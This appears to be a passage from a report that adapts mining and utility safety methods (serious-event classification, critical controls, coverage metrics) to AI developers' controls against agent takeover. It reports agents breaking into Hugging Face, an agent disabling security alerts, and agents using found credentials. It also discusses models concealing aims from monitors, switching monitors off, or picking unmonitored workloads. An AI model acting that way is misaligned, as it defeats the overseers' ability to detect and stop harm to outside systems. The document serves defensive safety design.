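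The energy threshold makes classification more consistent, but it sometimes misclassifies events. A one-kilogram spanner that falls 30 metres carries only about 300 joules, yet it can kill a worker it hits on the head. If it misses, the method puts the event in the lowest class. There is also little evidence that reviewers agree when they use the method. The working group tested it on 40 real cases but also used those cases to refine it, so they are a poor test of how well outsiders would apply it.

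Published guides differ on which events count as PSIFs. VelocityEHS counts an event even if no energy was released, provided that someone was credibly exposed and the controls were ineffective. The Institute's decision tree classifies the same event as an exposure. VelocityEHS also describes an alternative method, from the Campbell Institute and the National Safety Council, that relies on a qualitative judgement of the potential outcome. It advises companies to stick to one method. A company that switches between them could change its PSIF count without any change on its sites.

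### Where AI laws draw the line

AI has no equivalent of the joule, and the new laws mostly fall back on harm. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

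- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can "materially contribute" to an event without being its only cause, which partly addresses Kasirzadeh's objection to "directly". But a billion dollars lost through thousands of separate small frauds would not count, because the definition requires a "single incident".

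Developers have to report a narrower set of events, which the law calls critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. Theft of model weights or tampering with them counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk.

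Many serious near misses fall outside this definition. A thief could copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts had misunderstood an instruction, so it probably did not deceive anyone in the legal sense. The clearest case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

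OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to potential harm, but only for this kind of event.

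New York started with a much wider definition, which did not require anyone to be harmed. The RAISE bill that the State Assembly first considered defined a safety incident as any of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included an escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and an amendment followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

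The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Near misses that fall outside the definition still do not have to be reported.

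The European Union has a lower bar for harm. Its Code of Practice is voluntary and gives developers of the most capable models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying of its own weights
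- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

A single death is enough to trigger the duty to report, and a cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face break-in looks like such a breach, though it is legally unclear whether the duty covers a model still being tested. A developer must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm. It does not have to prove the cause, but the harm or breach must have happened.

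The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, near misses appear in the reporting rules only as supporting data in the report on a serious incident. An attempted breach that a developer stops in time does not require its own report.

| Rule | Is potential harm enough? | Near misses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Weight theft without injury; a break-in without injury or very large damage; an accidental failure of monitoring |
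| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE bill, as introduced | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Events outside the four kinds, or without such evidence |
| EU Code | No, but a serious cybersecurity breach counts without injury | An attempted breach that a barrier stops; an exposure that nobody exploits |

There is a reasonable case for the narrow definitions, because officials can usually establish whether someone died, whereas a developer and a regulator could argue for months over whether an agent's odd behaviour was "demonstrable evidence". The electric companies had the same problem with potential injuries. But under a narrow legal definition, an official count of zero would be little evidence of how close anyone came to a catastrophe. Such a definition also suits a developer's own register poorly, since the register can include doubtful cases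 without starting a legal dispute. The EU Code's recitals also give a practical reason to start early. By the time a developer becomes aware of a serious incident, the information about what led to it may be scattered or overwritten.

### A sorting rule for an AI developer

The invented developer can adapt the electric companies' four questions. First it needs a list of the catastrophes it is trying to prevent and, for each one, the abilities and access that a model would need to cause it. For a takeover of outside systems at scale, these are the hacking skills that the model has shown in tests, network access and credentials. Together they take the place of the 1,500 joules. Reviewers then ask of each event:

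1. Did the model have the abilities and access that a catastrophe on the list requires?
2. Did the agent, or a person using it, take an unauthorised step towards that catastrophe in the real world, rather than in a simulation?
3. Did catastrophic harm follow?
4. Was a required control missing or, if someone took such a step, did a control stop it?

If the answer to the first question is no, the event goes into the ordinary incident log. If the model had the abilities and access but nobody took an unauthorised step, the event is an *exposure* if a required control was missing, and is not recorded otherwise. An unauthorised step that a control stopped is a *stopped attempt*. If something else stopped it, such as luck or a lack of time, it is a *potential catastrophe*. Actual *catastrophes* form the last class.

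To call an outcome credible, a reviewer has to write down the steps that remained between the event and the catastrophe, and the model must have shown in tests that it can do each of them. This keeps reviewers from treating every mistake as a potential disaster, but it makes the register depend on the quality of the tests. If the tests miss an ability, reviewers will put some dangerous events in the ordinary log.

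The developer should count the four severe classes separately and never add them up. If the action monitor were off in 5% of the 10,400 high-risk workloads, 520 workloads a year would be affected, enough to obscure a handful of stopped attempts in a combined total. It also helps to enter one exposure per cause, along with its size. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers would be one entry with a size of 133 million exchanges.

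Here is how the rule works on three invented events.

An agent without network access or credentials misreads an instruction and deletes 40,000 files from a shared folder. Restoring them costs $200,000. Although this is the most expensive of the three events, it goes into the ordinary log because the agent had no means of reaching an outside system.

In a high-risk workload, another agent finds an administrator's key left in a file and uses it to log in to a supplier's server, which is on the list of approved addresses. It starts installing a program there, and the action monitor does not react. The agent stops only because its task reaches a time limit that the developer set to save money. The supplier loses nothing, and the developer removes the program the same day. But the same key opens 300 other servers, and the model has shown in tests that it can spread from one server to the next,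 so this event is a potential catastrophe. California would not require a report, because nobody was hurt, the damage was small and the agent deceived no one. The EU Code might require one within five days, depending on whether the breach counts as serious.

The third event is harder to classify. An agent with network access and credentials has to fetch a data file, but the address in its instructions does not work. It guesses a similar address, which belongs to another company, and tries to log in there. Network isolation blocks the connection. The agent notes the failure in its log and finishes the task another way.

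One careful reviewer would call this a stopped attempt, because the agent tried to enter a system it had no permission to use and only the isolation kept it out. Another would leave it out of the register, because the agent guessed an address wrongly, reported the failure openly and showed no sign of trying to go further. The second reviewer could add that a register full of wrong addresses would soon be as uninformative as the incident rate it was meant to improve on.

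The reviewers disagree about whether an agent's aim matters. Utilities do not have this problem with a falling beam, because a beam has no aim. An agent's aim is hard to establish, since its own account of its reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. It is therefore safer to answer the second question based on what the agent did, which would make this event a stopped attempt. The reviewers may still disagree about whether one login was a credible step towards taking over many systems.

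The developer can have two people classify each event independently and record where they disagree. If they agree that five stopped attempts in a year were severe and disagree on two more, it can report the total as five to seven. By the Poisson formula, five events are compatible with a long-run average of about 2 to 12 a year, and seven with about 3 to 14, so the disagreement here adds less uncertainty than the small number of events does. If the reviewers disagreed on most of the cases, the developer would have to rewrite the questions before it could use the count.

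## Choosing the critical controls and setting a standard for each

A register of severe events will have few entries in most years, so a developer also has to check the controls themselves. It can't check every control closely, and trying to would put most of the work into controls that matter little. Mining companies use a method called critical control management to pick out the few controls that matter most and set a standard for each.

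The method comes from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies. ICMM's *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) divides it into nine steps, six for planning and three for putting the plan into practice. ICMM's *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide* adds worked examples from an invented company called East Coast Coal.

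ICMM concentrates on a few controls because a 50-page hazard management plan often contains too many to monitor well. The method also assumes that mining companies already know most of their worst hazards and the right controls, and that most disasters happen because somebody failed to implement a known control, but AI developers can't safely make the same assumptions.

### Events, bowties and the test of a control

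After planning the project, a company chooses the events it most needs to prevent. ICMM recommends choosing them by their worst foreseeable consequence rather than their likelihood, because people are bad at judging how likely rare disasters are. For example, lightning seldom ignites methane in an underground mine, but such an ignition is foreseeable and could be disastrous. East Coast Coal includes any accident that could kill three or more people at once, and any repeated exposure that could cause serious illness or death. It then asks whether a design change could remove the hazard.

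For each remaining event, the company draws a bowtie diagram with the event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive controls go on the lines between the causes and the event, and mitigating controls go on the lines between the event and the consequences. In East Coast Coal's diagram for an underground explosion, one cause is sparks from the machine that cuts the coal. Sharp cutting picks and water sprays are preventive controls for that cause, and firefighting equipment is a mitigating control.

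People tend to fill such diagrams with everything the company does for safety. ICMM therefore tests each item against the strict definition of a control, asking whether it is a human act, an object or a system, whether it prevents or limits the event, and whether people can specify and check its performance. ICMM says that management plans, procedures, rules, training, supervision and maintenance are not controls. If a company lists the inspection of a pressure relief valve, the control is the valve. A "ventilation system" is too broad, so the company has to name the part that prevents the event.

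These distinctions matter because a procedure drawn as a barrier makes an event look better defended than it is. They also shorten the list. East Coast Coal's working group began with more than 60 possible controls, most of them for the explosion.

### Choosing the critical few

A critical control is one whose absence or failure would greatly raise the risk of the event even if all the other controls worked. ICMM reproduces a decision tree from the mining company BHP Billiton for identifying critical controls. A company using it first asks whether the control prevents the event from starting or, failing that, from escalating, and then whether it is the only barrier. If there are others, the company asks whether the control works against several risks and whether it is independent.

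The sharp picks prevent sparks that could start a fire. Water sprays also protect against fire, and the picks do not help against other risks, but ICMM classes the picks as critical because they work independently of the sprays. A rule against leaving diesel engines idling is not a critical control against exhaust fumes, because it only reduces the fumes and there are other ways to do that.

Whether two controls count as independent depends on the definition. One member of East Coast Coal's group objected that no two controls in a company are fully independent, because the same management runs them all. The group settled on a narrower meaning, under which the sprays are independent of the picks if they work even when the picks are blunt. This definition is practical, but the objection still matters, because a maintenance backlog could affect the picks and the sprays together. Later in the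 example, urgent ventilation repairs cause such a backlog, delaying maintenance on three cutting machines for three weeks.

The choice also remains a matter of judgement, and ICMM accepts that there is no single right answer. The three-question test comes from research by Maureen Hassall and colleagues. In AusIMM's *Fast Five with Professor Maureen Hassall*, she criticises the industry's reliance on subjective risk assessment.

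A company must also ask whether a control is strong enough for the event. One method in the ICMM guide rates controls on six levels. A control that relies on people's skill and judgement can reach level 3 at most, which is too low for the most severe events. A documented procedure with trained operators, fixed rules and regular checks can reach level 5, and automatic equipment can reach level 6.

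### The standard for a diesel cab

Each critical control then gets a performance standard. ICMM's example is the enclosed cab of a mining truck, which protects the driver from diesel exhaust particles that can cause cancer.

| Part of the standard | Enclosed cab |
|---|---|
| Objective | Keep particles in the cab well below the legal exposure limit |
| Required performance | Air pressure in the cab keeps particles out; an alarm sounds if the pressure drops too low; the intake filter is more than 99% efficient |
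| Supporting work | Staff calibrate the pressure indicator, inspect the filter housing before each shift, inspect the filter every 500 hours and replace it every 1,000 |
| Checks | Supervisors review the alarm log and the records of maintenance, calibration, inspection and replacement |
| Target | 100% of inspections and tests are satisfactory, or staff repair the fault before the truck goes back to work |
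| Trigger for shutdown, review or investigation | 5% of inspections and tests find ventilation faults that staff cannot or do not fix before the truck goes back to work |

The target allows faults in a truck's cab as long as someone repairs them before the truck goes back to work. If the mine makes 400 inspections and tests a month, it misses its target when one truck goes back with a faulty cab, and 20 such cases set off the trigger. With 1 to 19 cases, the mine can keep working, but the person responsible for the cabs has to improve the results.

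ICMM does not explain why the trigger is 5%, and it uses different triggers elsewhere. For the filter on a diesel engine's exhaust, any damage to the housing is enough to prompt action. Wolters Kluwer's *Discussing performance requirements based on the type of control* suggests a site might act when 20% of climbers fail to keep three points of contact with the ladder. These triggers are judgements and should depend on how the harm occurs. Diesel particles cause harm over years, so a few shifts in a leaky cab add little to a driver's risk. An explosion needs only one spark at the wrong moment, yet ICMM also uses 5% for blunt cutting picks.

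Another weakness is that the checks on the cab are all reviews of records. They can show that somebody logged an inspection, but a mine could pass them all without measuring the particles in a single cab. A good standard would include at least one direct test of whether the control achieves its purpose.

### Owners, checks and response

ICMM assigns an owner to the event, each critical control and each check. In the diesel example, a maintenance supervisor reviews the records and reports weekly to the maintenance superintendent, who owns the control. The mine manager owns the event and reviews the reports monthly. All three are line managers, who run the operation, rather than safety staff. At East Coast Coal, a senior manager argues that checking whether people do their work as intended is part of a line manager's job. Safety staff and internal auditors then check that the line managers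 do this checking properly.

Each site adapts the standards to its own conditions. East Coast Coal's first site has quartz in the rock above the coal, which makes sparks more likely, so the site adds regular rock sampling to its standard for the picks. But the site can't drop a control without approval from senior managers.

Owners report the state of each control as green, amber or red. ICMM suggests using either the average or the worst colour to summarise several controls. The average is risky because three green controls and one red would average between amber and green, even if the red one were the only barrier against one of the causes. ICMM also warns that a control that is always green may indicate faulty reporting.

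When a control reaches its trigger, the company may stop or slow part of the operation while it investigates. Investigators ask whether the control was designed for the situation, whether its operators understood it and whether the checks could have revealed the problem earlier. A company should not wait for an accident before investigating, and ICMM does not accept an accident-free record as evidence that the controls work.

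### The 2026 edition

In April 2026, ICMM published a new edition that merges the two guides. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports stronger criteria for identifying, implementing and verifying critical controls, and more direction on planning and leadership. *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* (Canadian Mining Journal, 2026) also mentions guidance on allocating resources, training staff and monitoring performance. The assessments of a company's maturity and readiness, which both articles describe as new, are probably revisions of older tools, because the 2015 guide already had a five-stage maturity chart and its companion had four questions about readiness.

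### Results in mining

Newmont and Rio Tinto, two of the largest mining companies, each reported for 2022 that it had gone four years without a death at work. Both credited programmes built around critical controls.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. ICMM's 26 members had 28 fatal accidents in 2025, or about 1.1 each. At that rate, a member of average size and risk would have about a 1% chance of going four years without one. The chance that at least one of 26 such members would do so is about 30%, but the chance that two or more would is only about 5%. The type of mine may be a better explanation than either luck or the method. Underground mines accounted for 27 of the 39 deaths in 2025, so a company that works mostly in open pits has an advantage whatever method it uses.

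The totals for all ICMM members are less encouraging. Deaths fell from 45 in 2021 to 33 in 2022 and then rose to 36 in 2023, as Jardim reported in *ICMM reports increase in fatalities among member companies* (2024). Engineering News' *ICMM reports third consecutive year of increased fatalities among member companies* gives 42 deaths for 2024, a figure sometimes misdated to 2025. After that rise, ICMM decided to revise its guidance, according to International Mining's *ICMM to revise critical control management guidance following fatality rise* (2025). Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026) gives 39 deaths for 2025 and a corrected 43 for 2024.

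ICMM describes this as a general increase since 2021, but 2021 was the worst of the five years, and the rise began only after 2022. The rise could also be due to chance. By the Poisson formula, 33 deaths are compatible with a long-run average of about 24 to 46 a year, and 43 with about 32 to 58. The true uncertainty is larger because one accident can kill several people. In 2025, for example, two accidents caused 13 of the 39 deaths. Neither the good years at two companies nor the bad years across the industry can show whether the method works, because there is no comparison with similar mines that did not use it.

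ICMM's analysis of individual accidents is more informative. CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls* (2026) reports that ICMM assessed 26 fatal accidents from 2025. The main problem was poor execution of a control in 19 of them, poor design in five, and a missing or unidentified control in two. This fits the assumption that most deaths happen despite known controls, but it also means that ten years of guidance have not ensured that members carry out those controls. Some of the 19 may be design failures, though, since Manuele found that many investigators stop once they have found a worker's error.

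Meanwhile, members' recordable injury rate fell to 2.21 per million hours, the lowest on record. CIM Magazine notes that ICMM found no consistent correlation between companies' injury and death rates. Of the 14 members without a death in 2025, five had above-average injury rates.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the original guidance, drew on a survey of ten mines and quarries in Queensland for his account of its successes and failures. Wilkinson, in *Preventing Unwanted Events Critical Controls*, reports good practice as well as room for significant improvement, and offers advice on how to get a clear picture of the controls without too much paperwork. ICMM members have also found it difficult to work out suitable checks, according to Wolters Kluwer. In October 2026 the subject of an industry panel was still AusIMM's *Why aren't risk assessments and critical controls reducing fatalities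 more effectively?*

The case for the method therefore rests more on its logic than on measured results. AI developers have another reason for caution, because miners have learned from many past disasters which controls they need, while nobody has yet investigated an AI catastrophe. So missing and badly designed controls could cause a larger share of failures in AI than the seven out of 26 in mining.

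### Which AI safety measures are controls

Many of the measures in AI safety frameworks fail the three-question test:

| Measure | Is it a control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No | They measure the hazard, and prevent nothing unless someone acts on the result |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards | No | It checks controls |
| A safety framework or a promise to pause | No | These are plans; the act of halting a run could be a control if staff can show that they are able to do it in time |
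| Risk reports, system cards and safety cases | No | They describe the controls or argue that they are adequate |
| Staff training, safety committees and incident reporting | No | They support controls |
| Sharing information with governments | No | It may help others to build controls |
| Weight security | Too broad | A limit on how much data can leave a server would pass |
| Monitoring after the fact | Only as part of a response | It limits harm only if someone acts on the findings in time |
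| Blocking classifiers, sandboxes, identity checks and shutdown | Yes | Each can directly stop or limit an event, and staff can test it |

A developer still needs most of the measures that do not qualify as controls. The sorting rule for severe events, for instance, depends on tests of what a model can do. But a framework made up only of tests, reports and committees would contain no barrier against a catastrophe.

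Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify. ICMM does not count training workers as a control, but training a model changes the product itself, and testers can measure how often the model refuses. If the event is a user getting help with a weapon, the model's refusal can reasonably count as a control. If the event is the model itself getting out of control, refusals should not count, because the developer would be relying on the model to protect against its own bad behaviour.

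### A bowtie for the invented developer

In the middle of the invented developer's bowtie, an agent takes over outside systems at scale. There are four causes on the left:

- An agent exceeds its permissions to finish an ordinary task.
- Hidden instructions in a web page or file turn an agent to an attacker's purposes.
- A model has acquired aims of its own in training and conceals them.
- A member of staff deliberately directs an agent to attack other systems.

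Permission limits, network isolation, the action monitor and human shutdown appear on all four lines, but they are not equally strong on each. A model that conceals its aims may also disguise its actions from the monitor. A dishonest staff member may be able to widen an agent's permissions or add an address to the approved list, which would leave the monitor as the main barrier. The developer can strengthen that line by making the access system block any such change until a second person approves it, a measure that would pass the test of a control.

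The right side shows the consequences, such as failures at hospitals or power companies whose computers the agent controls. Human shutdown appears here again because cutting the agent off from its model could limit the damage, unless the agent had already copied the model to computers outside the developer's reach. The developer can also cancel the agent's credentials and warn the owners of the affected systems. Cancelling every credential within ten minutes would be a control, but an emergency plan that mentions these actions is not.

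All four barriers qualify as critical because each works against several severe events. Permission limits and network isolation, for example, also make it harder for an agent to steal model weights. But human shutdown depends on the monitor, since the person on duty may never learn of an attempt that the monitor misses. It also depends on human judgement, which makes it weak for an event this severe. The developer can reduce both problems by having a second alarm, such as one triggered by a blocked connection, alert the person on duty, and by pausing the workload automatically until that person decides whether it may continue.

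### A standard for the action monitor

The monitor's standard can follow the pattern of the diesel cab's. In a presentation on performance standards, Young (2023) also includes whether a control can survive damage and how much it depends on other systems. Both matter here because an agent might interfere with the monitor. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the standard | Action monitor |
|---|---|
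| Objective | Hold back any action that would give an agent unauthorised access to an outside system, and alert the person on duty |
| Required performance | The monitor reads every action in every high-risk workload before it takes effect, holds back at least 95% of staged takeover attempts, and alerts the person on duty within one minute |
| Protection against failure | If the monitor stops, the workload pauses automatically; no agent has credentials that could change the monitor or switch it off |
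| Supporting work | Engineers retest the monitor whenever they change it or the agent's model, and staff on duty practise responding to alerts |
| Daily check | An engineer compares the list of workloads that received network access and credentials with the list of those the monitor read |
| Monthly checks | Testers from outside the monitor team stage 100 takeover attempts against the developer's own dummy servers, measure the time to each alert, and have a test agent try to switch the monitor off |
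| Owners | The head of infrastructure owns the event, the manager of the agent platform owns the monitor, and a named engineer or tester owns each check |
| Target | The monitor covers 100% of high-risk workloads and meets every other requirement |
| Stop trigger | Any one of these: a high-risk workload runs unmonitored; the monitor misses ten or more of the 100 staged attempts; an agent gets into an outside system without permission and the monitor does not hold it back; an agent disables or alters the monitor, even in a test |
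| Response | All high-risk workloads pause, and the head of infrastructure allows a restart only after staff have found and fixed the cause |

The daily check needs lists from two separate systems, because the monitor has no record of workloads it missed. The trigger for this check is a single unmonitored workload, because one would be enough for a takeover. With the 5% trigger from the diesel cab, the developer could let nine of its 200 high-risk workloads run unmonitored every week without having to stop.

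The staged attempts need a looser trigger, since no monitor catches everything and the results vary by chance. A monitor that misses 5% of such attempts will miss ten or more out of 100, and so set off the trigger, in about 3% of months, causing a needless stop roughly once in three years. If its miss rate rises to 20%, the monthly test will almost certainly set off the trigger. A rise to 10% would set it off in only slightly more than half of months, so the platform manager should investigate whenever the monitor misses more than five. Whether catching 95% is good enough depends on how often the other three barriers would fail at the same time, and on whether the staged attempts resemble real ones.

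A stop would interrupt only the high-risk workloads while the other 98% could continue, so managers would be more likely to accept it when a deadline is near. The trigger also takes effect without a manager's decision, which matters because the platform manager is responsible for both the monitor and getting the work done.

The agent that logged in to a supplier's server with an administrator's key would have set off this trigger. Investigators would then ask, as ICMM does, whether the control was designed for the situation. The server was on the list of approved addresses, and the designers may have set the monitor to treat every address on that list as safe. If so, the monitor worked as intended, and the developer would have to change the design before restarting the workloads.

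## Measuring whether controls are in place where the danger is

A performance standard describes how a control should work, but a control that meets its standard can still be missing from a job that needs it. Coverage is how often controls are in place on the jobs that need them. Builders and electric utilities have recently begun to measure it with the High-Energy Control Assessment (HECA), and researchers have tested whether firms with high HECA scores have fewer serious injuries.

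### How HECA works

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, introduced HECA to complement existing measures of safety such as the injury rate, which they consider seriously flawed. An observer visits a crew at work, lists every hazard above the 1,500-joule threshold and notes whether a direct control protects the workers from it. The score is:

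HECA = high-energy hazards with a direct control ÷ all high-energy hazards observed

A safeguard has to meet three conditions to count as a direct control:

1. It is designed and used for that particular hazard.
2. It removes the energy, or reduces workers' exposure to below the threshold, when they have installed, verified and used it properly.
3. It still works if someone makes an unintentional mistake during the job.

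A fall-arrest harness can meet all three conditions. But if nobody has inspected the harness on schedule, or the worker has clipped it to a weak anchor, the observer has to record the control as absent. Training and warning signs both fail the third condition.

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell give the example of a crew that uses a crane to lower a shelter over a pipe. The observer found nine high-energy hazards:

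| Hazard | Direct control in place? |
|---|---|
| The load falls | No |
| The load swings into someone | No |
| The crane runs into someone as it moves | No |
| Passing traffic hits someone | No |
| The crane tips over | Yes, the crew kept within its limits |
| The raised pipe falls | Yes, engineered supports |
| A cable or pulley fails | Yes, inspected rigging |
| Someone touches a power line | Yes, the power was off |
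| A gas cylinder explodes | Yes, inspected cylinders |

Five of the nine hazards had a direct control, so the score was 56%. The list of hazards is more useful than the percentage because it shows which four lacked a direct control, and the observer thought a solid barricade was the only feasible remedy for all four. The score also depends on judgement. Keeping a crane within its limits is partly up to the operator, so a stricter observer might not count that as a direct control, which would lower the score to 44%.

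The Edison Electric Institute has since written scoring rules, *The HECA Rulebook*, which require observers to watch real work and not rely on paperwork alone. If a control covers only part of a hazard, such as an insulating sleeve over half of a power line, observers count the hazard as exposed. The rulebook also sets the energy threshold at 500 foot-pounds, about 680 joules. This includes more hazards than a 1,500-joule threshold, so scores based on the two are not comparable. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell had urged the industry to keep a single definition.

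When a hazard has no feasible direct control, the Construction Safety Research Alliance at the University of Colorado Boulder requires at least two weaker controls of different kinds, chosen from physical obstacles, direct monitoring and visual reminders.

HECA's main statistical advantage is the amount of data it produces. A company that makes 100 observations a month has more than 1,000 scores after a year, but may have had only a handful of injuries. However, a precise score is only useful if it is related to serious injuries, and in 2023 nobody had tested whether it was. Even without such a test, the pipeline industry was already describing HECA as "predictive" in INGAA's *Implementation of Standardized Leading Safety Indicators in Contractor Safety Management Programs* (2024).

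### Does coverage predict serious injuries?

The first published test appeared in June 2026 in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues. They recruited 31 utilities and construction firms in the United States and Canada. Safety staff from each firm took a one-day course, passed a test and observed their own crews over three months in 2024. They made 560 HECA assessments and used a 15-item checklist to score 439 job briefings, the short meetings where a crew goes through the hazards before starting work.

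The firms supplied injury records for the 18 months before the observations and the four months after. The records covered 361 million hours of work and 106 serious injuries and fatalities (SIFs), which the team defined as deaths, near-deaths and permanent injuries. Four of the 106 were deaths.

The average firm had direct controls for a little over half of its high-energy hazards, and individual firms ranged from 17% to 92%. To see whether these scores predicted injuries in the following four months, the team fitted a Poisson model:

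expected injuries = hours worked × e^(a + b × score)

Here *a* sets the general level of injuries and *b* is the effect of one percentage point. For HECA and SIFs, *b* was −0.03. Since e^(−0.03) is 0.97, each extra point of HECA was associated with about 3% fewer SIFs, and ten extra points would be associated with about 26% fewer. For a firm with 1,000 full-time workers, the model predicts about 2.5 SIFs a year at a score of zero, 0.5 at 50% and fewer than 0.15 at 90%.

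The results for other injuries were less tidy:

| Injuries in the next four months | Per extra point of HECA | Per extra point of briefing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries and fatalities | 3% fewer | 7% more |
| Deaths alone | 8% fewer | No clear link |
| Injuries with days off work | 1% fewer | No clear link |
| Injuries with restricted work or a job transfer | 4% more | 3% fewer |
| Injuries with medical treatment only | 1% fewer | No clear link |
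| First-aid injuries | 2% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Total recordable incident rate (separate model) | No clear link | No clear link |

HECA did not predict the total recordable rate, which is unsurprising because most recordable injuries involve little energy. It is more troubling that firms with better briefings had more SIFs afterwards. Bayona and colleagues suggest that these firms may simply report serious injuries more consistently. That is possible, but if reporting habits can shift the SIF count by 7% per point, they could also have produced the 3% found for HECA.

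The 3% estimate is also based on very few injuries. At a steady rate, 106 SIFs in 22 months would mean only about 19 in the four months the model had to predict, so the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 5% per point. The result for deaths is based on at most four cases and is best ignored.

The type of firm may explain part of the link between HECA scores and SIFs. Utilities scored about 22 points higher than contractors on average, and the model for SIFs adjusted for hours worked but not for whether a firm was a utility. If utility work is less dangerous per hour for some other reason, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of HECA. Firms with fewer recordable injuries in the previous 18 months also had higher HECA scores, so good coverage may partly be a sign of a well-run firm. Bayona and colleagues do not claim to have shown that good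 coverage prevents injuries.

The observers did not always agree with each other either. When researchers and company staff rated the same tasks, their HECA scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The team had enough data to estimate agreement on HECA within only 11 firms, and some of those estimates were very imprecise. It dropped five firms for poor agreement on HECA or briefings and three more as outliers, which left 23 with usable HECA averages. All the firms had volunteered, and crews may have worked more carefully with an observer present.

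Hallowell helped invent and test HECA, so a replication by another group would be valuable. For now, the study is modest evidence that higher coverage is associated with fewer serious injuries. The stronger reason to measure coverage is that a control can't prevent harm if it isn't in place.

### Coverage at the invented developer

An AI developer can calculate coverage in the same way, with high-risk workloads in place of high-energy hazards. Suppose the invented developer looks back at one week before it introduced its standard for the action monitor:

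| Workloads | Number | Monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,730 | 99.3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,850 | 98.5% |

That week, 80 agents with network access and credentials ran unmonitored, but a manager who saw only the 98.5% would have little reason to worry. The overall figure can hardly reveal such a gap, since it could be as high as 98% even if the developer monitored none of its high-risk workloads. Harmless workloads swamp high-risk ones in this figure, just as minor incidents swamp serious ones in the incident rate.

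Such a gap could easily arise. Engineers usually connect a monitor to the standard platform first, because most work runs there, but workloads with unusual access are often experiments that someone set up separately.

The gap in coverage also limits how much a better monitor can help. Suppose a monitor reads 60% of high-risk workloads and stops 95% of the takeover attempts in them. If attempts are equally likely in all high-risk workloads, it stops 60% × 95% = 57% of them overall. Raising its detection rate to 99% would increase that to only 59%, while extending the old monitor to 90% of workloads would increase it to about 86%. The 57% may be too optimistic, because an attacker or an agent that knew which workloads were unmonitored could choose those.

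The developer needs a coverage figure for each of its four barriers and needs to know where the gaps overlap. Suppose network isolation is missing from 20 of the 200 high-risk workloads. If all 20 are among the 80 without a monitor, 20 agents a week lack both barriers. If none of them are, every agent has at least one of the two. Coverage is 90% for isolation and 60% for the monitor in both cases, but the first case is much more dangerous.

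The three conditions for a direct control help decide what counts as covered. Permission limits and network isolation can meet them because they restrict an agent whatever mistakes the agent makes. The action monitor is harder to classify. It holds back dangerous actions without waiting for a person, but it misses some, so it only reduces the danger. A monitor that only sent alerts would be like direct monitoring on a building site, which counts as one of the weaker controls. Human shutdown fails the third condition because someone has to notice the problem and react correctly.

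EEI's rule on partial coverage also applies here, so a workload should count as uncovered if the monitor reads an agent's final answer but not the commands the agent ran along the way. EEI excludes dangers to the public from HECA, but that exclusion does not apply, because a takeover of outside systems would mainly harm people unconnected to the developer.

### What developers disclose about coverage

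OpenAI says its monitors cover all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most capable models, which is the closest disclosure to the 60% in the example. The claim is useful because it concerns those models rather than all traffic, though it is self-reported.

OpenAI's earlier practice was different. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, research workloads often run without the safeguards it applies to its products, and the blocking classifiers were off during the evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers, who learned of the break-in a week later. Yet OpenAI already had a suitable control, a mode it offers customers in which a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary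 experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the agent runs it tested.

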